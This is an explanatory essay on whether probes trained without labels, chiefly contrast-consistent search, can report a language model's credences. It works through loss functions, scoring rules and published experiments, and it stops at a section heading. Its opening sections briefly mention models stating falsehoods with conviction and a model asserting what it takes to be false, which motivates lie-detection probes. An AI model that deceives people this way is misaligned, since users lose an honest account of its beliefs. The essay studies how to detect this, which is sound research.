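# Can a probe trained without labels report a language model's credences? Confidence losses and strictly proper scoring rules

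## What would it mean for a probe to report a model's credence?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes many layers of intermediate numbers before it produces these probabilities. To find out what information the intermediate numbers carry, a researcher can train a probe, a much smaller model that takes some of them as input and answers a question about the text. If the question is whether a statement is true, the probe usually outputs a number between 0 and 1.

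Such a number looks like a probability, and some researchers interpret it as the model's credence, or degree of belief, in the statement. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use the outputs of their probes as estimates of the probability that a model assigns to a statement. They trained their probes on statements with known truth-values. The interpretation is much more doubtful for probes trained without such labels.

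Researchers have reason to look for credences inside a language model because its answers are a poor guide to them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the usual ways of measuring confidence from answers. A researcher can prompt the model for a percentage, ask the same question 100 times and count the answers (95 answers of "David Fincher" for the director of *Fight Club* would suggest a confidence of about 95%), or look up the probability that the model gives to the word "True" as its next token. But Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that models state falsehoods with great conviction, and that a model can answer a question about its beliefs in a way that suits its training without using any internal record of them. Researchers can get round this problem with people by paying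 them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. However, anyone with the model's files can inspect every number it computes, which isn't possible with a person.

### From a statement to a number

Given the statement "The earth is round", a language model splits it into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model recomputes every token's vector from its current value and the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Only the activations for "round", the last word, can draw on the whole statement. If the model computes whether the statement is true, those activations are a sensible place to look for the result, and Levinstein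 and Herrmann used the ones from late layers.

A linear probe receives only the activation, not the sentence. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and adds an offset. The result, called the logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^−z) for a logit z, converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1 (real ones have thousands), and the probe had weights 0.6 and 0.3 and an offset of −0.05. The logit would be 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the output would be 0.70. If we read 0.70 as a probability, the odds are 7 to 3, and the logit is the logarithm of those odds. But the arithmetic doesn't make the output a probability, since the sigmoid would also convert a measure of sentence length to a number between 0 and 1.

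The training determines what the weights pick out. In supervised training, the researcher labels each statement 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to move the outputs towards the labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 statements for this purpose, on subjects from animals to inventions. For example, "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is labelled 1 and "Rome is the name of a country" is labelled 0.

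The best-known label-free method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues published in 2022. It trains a probe on pairs of opposed texts, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", without labels for which one is true. Training minimises a loss that penalises the probe when its outputs for the two texts don't sum to about 1, or when both are close to 0.5.

The method is attractive because it needs no labels. Researchers can label only statements that are settled and unambiguous, and a model's opinion on those is seldom worth having. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example that unemployment will increase if the minimum wage goes up to $15 an hour. Any label of 1 or 0 for that statement would be controversial, but the method can still use it, because it needs only the statement and its negation.

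### Credence and categorical belief

The word "belief" covers two attitudes. Categorical belief is all-or-nothing. A person believes a statement, disbelieves it or suspends judgement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains. Credence comes in degrees between 0 and 1. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that it will be sunny tomorrow, but her credence is about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second.

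On a common proposal, believing a statement means having a credence in it above some threshold, often set between 0.5 and 1. If the threshold is 0.55, credences of 0.6 and 0.95 both count as belief, even though 0.6 is odds of 3 to 2 and 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1. Someone who knows only that a person believes a statement can't tell which of these credences the person has.

The threshold itself is contentious. Jackson discusses the standard difficulty, a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. Someone who holds one ticket should have a credence of 0.99 that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she should believe it will lose, because by the same reasoning she should believe that every ticket will lose, including the winning one.

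In practice, probing researchers decide by convention which statements count as believed, and the convention can be loose. Dies and colleagues use a probe with three outputs, for "true", "false" and "neither", and count a statement as believed if "true" gets the largest share. Since the three shares sum to 1, a statement with a share only slightly above a third could count as believed, just like one with a share of 0.99.

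### What an output of 0.7 might be

Suppose a probe outputs 0.7 for some statement. On the least demanding reading, this number is a score used only for ranking. A statement at 0.7 is ranked as more likely to be true than one at 0.6, but the size of the difference has no meaning. Researchers usually measure success at ranking by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement gets a higher score than a randomly drawn false one. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, stress that this measure depends only on the order of the scores. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the AUROC the same.

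Alternatively, 0.7 might be a calibrated forecast, meaning that about 70% of the statements to which the probe gives 0.7 are true. Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error, which sorts the outputs into bins and averages the gap in each bin between the average output and the share of true statements, giving fuller bins more weight. This depends only on the probe's outputs and the facts, not on the model's credences.

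Or 0.7 might be the model's own credence, though whether models have credences is an open question. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, a credence would be an internal tag that marks a sentence with some level of confidence and that the model uses to determine its output. On this reading, 0.7 is correct if the tag's value is 0.7, even if every statement with that tag is false.

A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model has credences and is overconfident. Its credence is 0.9 in each of 100 statements about geography, 70 of which are true, and 0.6 in each of 100 statements about medicine, 40 of which are true. Three probes read its activations.

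| | Geography (100 statements) | Medicine (100 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that are true | 70 | 40 |
| Model's credence in each | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Output of a probe that only ranks | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Output of a calibrated probe | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Output of a probe that reports credence | 0.90 | 0.60 |

All three probes rank the geography statements above the medicine statements, so they have the same AUROC (about 0.65, counting ties as half). They could even share a direction in activation space and differ only in the offset and in how steeply the output rises along that direction. An output of 0.70 appears twice in the table, for different statements, but the model doesn't have a credence of 0.7 in any of them. The probe that reports credence faithfully has a calibration error of 0.2, because its outputs reproduce the model's overconfidence.

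Different sets of probabilities can be calibrated on the same statements. A probe that gave 0.55 to all 200 statements would be perfectly calibrated, since 110 of them are true, but it wouldn't distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

Keeling and Street make the same distinction between measuring a model's credences and merely eliciting calibrated probabilities from it. They quote Lin and colleagues' observation that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating someone who is. Recent probing work has attempted both. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to estimate the chance that a model's forecast of a future event is correct, and got a much lower calibration error than that of the model's stated confidence. Someone deciding whether to act on the forecast needs that estimate, whatever the model's credence was. Dies and colleagues go further and treat calibrated outputs as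 the model's belief probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't justify that step, because the credences of an overconfident model like the invented one differ from calibrated probabilities.

The difference matters in practice. Suppose a model tells a nurse that two drugs are safe to give together. If its credence is 0.95, the answer is a firm opinion. If its credence is 0.6, the answer is little better than a guess, and she should check elsewhere. At 0.05, the model is asserting something it takes to be false, the case that matters most to people who want a lie detector. A probe that reported 0.99 when the model's credence was 0.6 would hide the model's uncertainty.

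Using the calibrated forecast in place of the credence causes a different problem. In the invented model, the medical statements have a forecast of 0.4 and a credence of 0.6. The forecast is better for deciding about the drugs, but a lie detector that used it would report a lie whenever the model asserted one of these statements, even though the model weakly believes them all and any error would be an honest mistake.

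### The claim about label-free probes

Levinstein and Herrmann write that the outputs of a trained CCS probe "do not correspond to the credences or subjective probabilities of the model". Their reason is that CCS penalizes hedging, and this pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 whatever the model's credence. They think such a probe shows, at best, what the model categorically believes.

A footnote adds a more general argument. The CCS loss, they observe, is not a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning roughly a penalty that a forecaster can expect to minimise only by stating their actual credence. To train a probe with a strictly proper rule one would need the truth-values of the statements, and that means supervised learning. The passage is short, and the footnote is two sentences long. (The journal *Philosophical Studies* published a revised version of the paper in 2024.)

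Label-free probing can be used on statements that nobody can label. But if the argument holds in full generality, it can't tell a firm belief from a hesitant one, and hesitant beliefs are presumably common among those statements.

It is less clear that the argument holds in general. A strictly proper rule seems to need truth-values almost by definition, since it scores a stated probability against what turned out to be the case. But some other constraint might fix the probe's outputs without any labels, in which case labels aren't necessary. Labels may not be sufficient either. Suppose a probe is trained on the invented model with labels and a strictly proper rule, and the model's activations separate geography from medicine but nothing finer. Training will move the probe's outputs to 0.7 and 0.4, the frequencies of truth in the two subjects, but the model's credences are 0.9 and 0.6.

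## How is a probe trained without labels, and why do its outputs move towards 0 and 1?

CCS can be trained without labels because exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is the right answer to a yes-or-no question, so their probabilities should sum to 1. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) built a training procedure on this fact in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a model has learned about the world even when the text it produces is false, for instance because its training data repeat a common misconception.

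### The method step by step

The researcher starts with a list of questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes a contrast pair for each, which is one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Any two mutually exclusive answers will do, so for a film review they could be "positive" and "negative". The language model processes both texts with its weights fixed, and the researcher records an activation for each text, usually at the last token.

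The two activations in a pair differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that picked up the ending would be useless. It could output 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text, which would give perfectly opposed outputs and the answer "Yes" to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues compute the average activation of all the "Yes" texts and subtract it from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one of the numbers in the activation averages 5 over the "Yes" texts and −3 over the "No" texts. A "Yes" text with a value of 6 now gets 1, and a "No" text with a value of −4 gets −1. Both groups average 0 after the subtraction, so no linear probe can put all the "Yes" texts on one side and all the "No" texts on the other. (A non-linear probe still might, and Levinstein and Herrmann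 trained some that did.)

The probe has the linear form described earlier. Call its output p for the "Yes" text and q for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights and the offset to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

L(p, q) = (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is 0 when the two outputs sum to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to every text would achieve this without distinguishing true texts from false ones. The second term, the confidence loss, excludes that solution by penalising the smaller of the two outputs. Burns and colleagues note that a probe could minimise the confidence loss alone by outputting 0 for everything, which the consistency loss excludes. They train the probe from random weights for 1,000 passes through the data, do this ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

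After training, p and 1 − q are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". They may differ, so the method averages them. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the average is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. The method answers "Yes" if the average is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p is larger than q. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore give the same answer as outputs of 0.99 and 0.01.

The loss does not tie high outputs to truth. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the offset changes each output p to 1 − p, so a pair at (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.9). The outputs still sum to 1 and the smaller one is still 0.1, so the loss is unchanged. Training could just as well produce a probe that gives high outputs to false statements. To deal with this, Burns and colleagues scored both the predictions and their opposites and took the higher accuracy. Their evaluation therefore used labels, though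 only to make one binary choice for each test set, and no CCS probe scored this way can fall below 50% accuracy.

The paper's appendix sketches a way to determine without labels which side of the probe's output means "true". If the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "the earth is flat" on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false. The conjunction "cats are mammals and the earth is flat" must then be false, so the side it falls on is the false side. This works only if the language model evaluates conjunctions correctly and the probe responds to them as it does to simple statements. Choosing the wrong side would turn a credence of 0.9 into 0.1.

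### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, all from 2021 or earlier, and ten datasets that ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They compared it with a zero-shot method and a labelled probe. In the zero-shot method, the researcher asks the model the question and takes the answer to which the model gives the higher probability. A "calibrated" version moves the threshold until half of the predictions fall on each side; "calibrated" here does not mean that probabilities match frequencies. The labelled probe, which they treated as a ceiling, was a logistic regression on the same activations.

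CCS had a mean accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot and 83.7% for the labelled probe. These averages exclude one of the six models, T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS's accuracy ranged from 61.7% on GPT-J to 82.1% on UnifiedQA.

CCS also remained accurate when Burns and colleagues put absurd answers in front of each question. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result therefore doesn't show that the absurd answers led the model to output false answers while its activations still recorded the truth.

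All of these figures are accuracies, and accuracy depends only on whether p is larger than q. Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the length of a probe's weight vector does not affect its accuracy. A probe could have scored 71.2% with all its outputs between 0.49 and 0.51, or with all of them very close to 0 or 1. Burns and colleagues call the outputs probabilities, but they leave "calibrating its probabilities" to future work.

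### Why hedging always costs more

To illustrate the problem, Levinstein and Herrmann consider a probe that, at some point in training, outputs 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation. The losses for this pair and some alternatives are as follows.

| Outputs (p, q) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
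| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The formula doesn't include the language model's credence. If the model's credence in the statement is 0.6, a probe that outputs 0.6 has a loss of 0.16, and it can reduce that to 0.0001 by outputting either 0.99 or 0.01. Those outputs would have the same loss if the credence were 0.5 or 0.95. In CCS, their loss is also the same whether the statement is true or false. A loss based on the truth would penalize some of these moves, since the squared error of an output of 0.99 for a false statement is about 0.98.

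As a second justification for the confidence loss, Burns and colleagues suggest that it enforces the law of excluded middle, on which every statement is either true or false. But the law allows any degree of doubt about which it is. Someone who is unsure whether it will rain tomorrow can be certain that it either will or won't, and credences of 0.6 and 0.4 respect that certainty because they sum to 1. The law justifies pushing outputs to 0 and 1 only if the outputs are supposed to be truth-values, which fits badly with calling them probabilities.

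One might still expect a probe with no information to settle on one half. It doesn't. Suppose the probe can't distinguish the members of any pair and has to give every text the same output c. The loss is then

(2c − 1)² + c² = 5c² − 4c + 1.

When the probe gives the same value c to a statement and its negation, the slope of the loss is 10c − 4, so the loss is lowest at c = 0.4, where it is 0.2, compared with 0.25 at c = 0.5. An uninformed probe therefore does best by giving both statements 0.4, which is incoherent if these are probabilities. Moving c slightly below 0.5 adds almost nothing to the consistency loss, which is flat there, but lowers the confidence loss by more. Averaging at inference hides this, because (0.4 + (1 − 0.4))/2 = 0.5, but the probe's output for a single statement is still 0.4.

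The outputs don't stay at 0.4 either, unless the two activations in each pair are indistinguishable to the probe. If they differ along some direction, even one unrelated to truth, the probe can use that difference to separate the two logits. At an output of 0.4 the logit is −0.405. If the probe raises one logit by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, the outputs become 0.52 and 0.29, and the loss drops from 0.20 to 0.12. The drop is the same whichever statement gets the higher output. A labelled probe that separated its pairs at random would do worse than one that stayed at 0.5, because about half of its guesses would be wrong. A CCS probe lowers its loss whichever way it guesses, so its outputs move away from the middle even when it has no information about which statement is true.

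### What sets the size of the outputs

Once a probe gives one member of a pair an output above 0.5 and the other an output below 0.5, it can reduce the loss without learning anything more about them. Suppose the outputs are 0.6 and 0.4, so the logits are 0.405 and −0.405. Multiplying all the weights and the offset by a number k greater than 1 multiplies the logits by k, but doesn't change the probe's direction in activation space or its answer. The outputs become 0.69 and 0.31 with k = 2, 0.88 and 0.12 with k = 5, and 0.983 and 0.017 with k = 10, where the loss is 0.0003.

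The same holds for any pair with one positive and one negative logit. If the logits are a and −b, multiplying them by k gives outputs of σ(ka) and σ(−kb), where σ is the sigmoid. As k grows, these outputs go to 1 and 0 and the loss goes to 0, though it may rise first. For example, logits of 2 and −0.1 give outputs of 0.88 and 0.48, which sum to far more than 1. The loss is 0.35, higher than for a probe with all its weights at zero. At k = 10 the loss is 0.14, and at k = 100 it is close to 0.

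Now suppose that every pair in the training data has logits of opposite signs. The total loss approaches 0 as k increases but is above 0 at every finite k, so no set of weights minimizes it. Whatever weights training reaches, large enough weights in the same direction would have a lower loss. Schouten and Bloem reach the same conclusion for a slightly different version of the confidence loss, whose minimum requires infinite logits.

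The weights of a labelled probe trained by logistic regression also grow without limit if the activations separate true from false statements perfectly. But a single statement on the wrong side stops the growth in that direction, because scaling up the weights keeps increasing the loss on that statement. In CCS, wrong answers don't stop the growth, because larger weights lower the loss just as much for a probe that gets every pair backwards as for one that gets every pair right.

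In practice, training has to stop at some point. Burns and colleagues start with a weight vector of length 1 and make 1,000 passes over the data with a fixed learning rate. Their optimiser, AdamW, can also shrink the weights slightly at each step. With the same activations, stopping after 100 passes would normally give milder outputs, and continuing for 10,000 would give more extreme ones. Adding a penalty on large weights would make the best weights finite, but the researcher would have to choose its strength, and that choice would affect how confident the probe looks. None of these choices depends on what the language model believes. Picking the run with the lowest loss out of ten adds a further bias towards extreme outputs, because if two runs find equally consistent directions, the one with more extreme outputs has the lower loss.

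Trained probes end up with outputs near 0 and 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried and failed to reproduce CCS, the average output at one late layer was 0.990 for the plain statements and 0.012 for their negations, although only about half of each were true.

Some pairs can stop the weights from growing indefinitely. If both logits in a pair are positive, scaling them up moves both outputs towards 1 and the pair's loss towards 2. If both are negative, the outputs move towards 0 and the loss towards 1. For example, suppose nine pairs have logits of 1 and −1, a tenth has logits of −0.5 and −1, and training can change only the scale. The scale would grow indefinitely with the nine pairs alone, but adding the tenth makes the total loss lowest at a scale of about 2, where the outputs for each of the nine are 0.88 and 0.12.

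The output of 0.88 is a compromise between nine pairs whose loss would fall with larger weights and one whose loss would fall with smaller weights, not a sign that the model holds a belief with some reservation. If two of the ten pairs were like the tenth, the outputs for the other eight would drop to about 0.82, even if the model's credence in those eight statements stayed the same.

The tenth pair is misleading for a different reason. At a scale of 2, the probe outputs 0.27 for "Yes" and 0.12 for "No", so it scores both answers as probably false. That might happen with a question such as whether the present king of France is bald, where both answers presuppose that France has a king. After averaging, the result is 0.57, which looks like a weak "Yes" and can't be distinguished from the output for a question on which the model was evenly balanced.

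### Whether distance can still rank statements

A defender of CCS could accept all this and make the weaker claim that the outputs rank statements by the model's confidence. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes their scale but not their order. So even if an output of 0.99 isn't a credence, the model may still be surer of a statement with a logit of 6 than of one with a logit of 2. Recalibration might then supply the missing scale.

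I think this reply is right about the logic of the argument, and the fact that the loss favours extreme outputs doesn't refute it.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS reveals at best categorical beliefs. This excludes such a ranking, which would give more information than a list of what the model believes but less than a set of credences.

The reply does need an assumption, though, namely that position along the probe's direction reflects confidence. Training chooses the direction as well as the scale, and the confidence loss influences that choice. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show how. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two members along some candidate direction. Mean subtraction makes both average 0 over the dataset, so the variance of the difference between them is

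Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The squared terms are large when positions are far from 0, which is what the confidence loss favours. The last term adds to the total when the two positions have opposite signs, which is what the consistency loss favours. A CCS probe will therefore tend towards directions along which the members of a pair lie far apart, whatever property separates them.

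Schouten and Bloem looked for this tendency in probes trained on the activations of Meta's Llama-2-7B. They compared each probe's direction with the principal components of the activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. On a dataset of film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Probes trained with the consistency loss alone had almost no component in the high-variance directions.

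This preference often helps. On statements about which country a city is in, the full loss gave an accuracy of 99%, the confidence loss alone 98% and the consistency loss alone only 70%. So the confidence loss contributes much to finding an accurate direction, even though it makes the outputs worse as probabilities. But if a direction is chosen because the activations spread out along it, distance along it may measure almost anything. When Schouten and Bloem solved directly for the most contrastive direction in COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects, it tracked sentiment, so ranking the statements by distance along it would order them by how pleasant they are. For a story about a host serving dinner, "His guests went hungry" was at 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" at −2.3.

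Even if a direction tracks truth, distance along it could depend on a sentence's wording as well as on the model's confidence. The accuracies reported in 2022 can't show whether it does, because they don't take distance into account. A proper test would compare the distances with an independent measure of the model's confidence.

Scaling the logits preserves the order of the outputs for single statements, but it can change the order of the averaged outputs. Suppose one pair has logits of 4 and −0.1 and another has logits of 1 and −1. Their averaged outputs are 0.75 and 0.73, so the first pair ranks higher. If all the logits are multiplied by 5, the averages become 0.81 and 0.99, and the second pair ranks higher. A ranking based on averaged outputs therefore depends partly on when training stopped. Ranking by the difference between the two logits avoids this problem. It also avoids ties from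 rounding, which are common when outputs are extreme. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) found a confidence of at least 0.999999 in language models' answers to 283 of 600 multiple-choice questions, and they had to use exact log-probabilities to tell these apart.

### Entropy minimisation

Researchers also train whole language models without labels to make them more confident. Entropy minimisation lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over the options. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.67 at p = 0.6 and 0.06 at p = 0.99. Like the confidence loss, entropy falls as the larger probability grows, whether or not the more probable option is correct.

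Maximizing confidence can improve a model's answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports higher scores on several mathematics and science benchmarks, across a range of models trained without external supervision. The largest gains are less impressive than they look, because some of the mathematics models initially scored at or near zero for not following the instructions. The paper also names overconfidence as a potential pitfall.

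Accuracy can rise while the probabilities get worse. Suppose a model gives one option 0.6 and the other 0.4 on each of ten questions, and the more probable option is correct on six of them. The model is perfectly calibrated. If it picks its answers at random according to these probabilities, it will get 5.2 right on average (six questions at 0.6 and four at 0.4). If training then raises the probability of the more probable option to 1 on every question, the model will get six right, but its probabilities will no longer show any uncertainty, even though four of its ten answers are wrong.

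*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration after a related kind of training. The model answers each question many times, and the training treats its most common answer as correct. The model then learns to state a confidence of 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 20.4% to 26.7%. Its calibration error fell only from 0.739 to 0.595, which is still very high. On a set of factual questions, the error fell from 0.859 to 0.836.

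The lack of labels can't be the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues set the target for each answer to the share of attempts that produced it, the errors were 0.065 and 0.155. The all-or-nothing target gives an answer that wins by 17 attempts to 15 the same confidence as a unanimous one.

Training of this sort can also reinforce itself, because as the model grows more consistent, the majority answer's margin increases, which strengthens the training towards that answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that, without a safeguard, the model can end up giving the same wrong answer every time with a confidence near 1. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop and finds that wrong majorities are much more common on difficult questions.

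Sumit and colleagues provide evidence on the ranking reply, though from self-training rather than a probe or an explicit entropy loss. They had a model with 1.7 billion parameters answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. The original model was already badly overconfident, averaging 96% confidence on multiple-choice questions but getting 57% right. To measure any change from training, they first corrected this overconfidence by dividing the model's logits by a constant of about 10.5, fitted on labelled questions. Dividing the logits is the same operation as shrinking a probe's weights. When they applied the same constant after the final round, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

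Accuracy hardly changed, and the AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.704, a difference within the noise. These results favour the defender of ranking, since the order mostly survived while the scale drifted. But accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, so the ranking got worse at the top, where someone looking for firm beliefs would rely on it most.

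The same experiments show that label-free training doesn't have to increase confidence. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.6, that answer will make up about 60% of a fair sample of its output, and training on such a sample leaves the probability unchanged on average. Sumit and colleagues traced the extra confidence to training on each answer twice and to a sampling method that cut off unlikely words. When they removed both, the entropy of the model's output stayed flat over the rounds, although they ran this version only once. Similar changes wouldn't fix CCS, because its loss pushes outputs towards 0 and 1 however the data are sampled.

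## Do the extreme outputs at least show which statements the model believes?

An output of 0.99 from a CCS probe might still show that the model believes the statement, even though it isn't a credence. Levinstein and Herrmann allow no more than this, and their own experiments suggest that CCS can fall well short of it. Other researchers still read the outputs more generously. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for example, treats a CCS output as the model's internal estimate of whether a proposition is true.

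The outputs show categorical belief only if the probe's direction separates the statements the model believes from those it disbelieves. CCS training doesn't test for this, because any direction that gives the two members of each pair opposite, extreme outputs has a low loss.

### The failed reproduction on LLaMA 30b

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They used simple sentences about science and companies, such as "The earth orbits the sun", and paired each with its negation. They reported these results for three late layers.

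| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain sentences | Average output, negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses are very low compared with the 0.25 that a probe would get by giving 0.5 to everything. But accuracy over all the training runs was only 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest score a CCS probe can get.

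The average outputs show that, at the last layer and the fourth from last, the probe gave almost every plain sentence a number near 1 and almost every negation a number near 0. About half of the plain sentences were true, so a probe that only detects the word "not" is right about half the time. At the eighth layer from the end, the averages were close to 0.5, but the low loss means that most individual outputs must have been extreme. That probe split the pairs by some other property, which Levinstein and Herrmann didn't identify and which had no visible connection with truth.

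They had normalised the mean and spread of each group to hide the negation, but the probes in the table were non-linear, with a hidden layer of 100 units. Suppose one number in the activation takes the values −1, −1 and 2 for three plain sentences and 1, 1 and −2 for their negations. Both groups have the same mean and spread, and no single cut-off separates them. A non-linear probe can still separate them by giving high outputs to −1 and 2 and low outputs to 1 and −2.

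This makes the result weaker evidence against the linear probes that Burns and colleagues mainly used. Levinstein and Herrmann say that accuracy stayed low under various methods and settings, but they give detailed figures only for the non-linear probes. Schouten and Bloem had more success with linear probes on Llama-2-7B. They trained the probes from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets. With activations from the answer token, accuracy averaged 99% or 100% on three sets of simple statements. On SNLI and RTE, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71% and 54% respectively. The accuracy on SNLI had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, although the probes differed only in their starting weights. Schouten and Bloem attribute such unreliability to datasets whose pairs differ in more than one property.

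CCS can therefore distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly or fail completely, and a low loss doesn't show which has happened. In the LLaMA experiment, the layer with the lowest loss had an accuracy of 56.8%.

Perhaps LLaMA 30b had no suitable direction for CCS to find. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained labelled probes on plain statements and tested them on the negations. The probes failed to beat chance on any of six topics with Llama-2-7B, but beat it on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that weaker models lack a consistent representation of truth. They raise this against Levinstein and Herrmann's separate tests of labelled probes, but it could explain the CCS result too. It wouldn't make CCS outputs easier to interpret, because a researcher would get outputs of 0.99 even from a model with no suitable direction.

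### Truth and common belief

Levinstein and Herrmann also have a conceptual objection, which would apply even if the normalisation worked. The probabilities of any proposition and its negation sum to 1. The negation of "x is true and commonly believed" is "x is false or not commonly believed", so their probabilities sum to 1 just as those of "x" and "not x" do. The same holds for any other property in place of "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann add that testing for all the laws of probability would exclude some properties but wouldn't come close to isolating truth.

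The arithmetic is right, but this example doesn't quite fit CCS. The consistency loss compares the outputs for "x" and "not x", and "not x is true and commonly believed" isn't the negation of "x is true and commonly believed". Suppose most people think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which it isn't. Probes that perfectly detected the following properties would give these outputs.

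| Property detected | "The Wall is visible" | "The Wall is not visible" | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Commonly believed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combined property has a high loss here, unless the probe applies a different rule to negated sentences. But "commonly believed" on its own, which Levinstein and Herrmann also mention, has a loss of 0, so the objection still holds with that simpler example.

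This example is awkward for CCS because Burns and colleagues wanted a method that would work when a model's training data repeat a misconception. In those cases truth and common belief give opposite answers, and a probe that tracks either one has a perfect loss. In an ordinary dataset the two nearly always give the same answer, so high accuracy wouldn't show which one the probe had found.

### A theorem about arbitrary answers

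Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something more general. Take a list of yes-or-no questions and choose an answer to each in any way at all, for instance by tossing a coin. Let h be 1 if the chosen answer is "Yes" and 0 if it is "No". Now consider a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Its loss on every pair is

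(h + (1 − h) − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because the first bracket is 0 and so is either h or 1 − h. No probe can have a lower loss, and the averaged output is h, the result of the coin toss.

Their second theorem starts from any probe and, wherever its answer differs from the coin's, replaces both of its outputs, p and q, with 1 minus their value. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum changes from 0.1 above 1 to 0.1 below it, so the consistency loss stays the same. To keep the confidence loss the same too, Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that squares the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q, which is 0.1 before and after the change. Reversing the sign of a probe's weights flips all of its answers together, but this construction can flip them one at a time. With ten questions there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and for each of them some probe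 has the same loss as the original.

The theorems assume that a probe can be any function, and the first theorem also requires outputs of exactly 0 and 1, which a sigmoid only approaches. Farquhar and colleagues say they prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe might not be able to represent them, and training might not find them.

Requiring a probe to be linear does little to restrict it when the dataset is small. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 500 training pairs, some linear probe can usually fit almost any choice of answers to those pairs. Testing on new questions would rule out a probe fitted to coin tosses, but not one fitted to common belief. In an Alignment Forum post about their work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that any success of CCS has to come from its inductive biases, the tendencies of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather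 than others with the same loss.

### Banana and Shed

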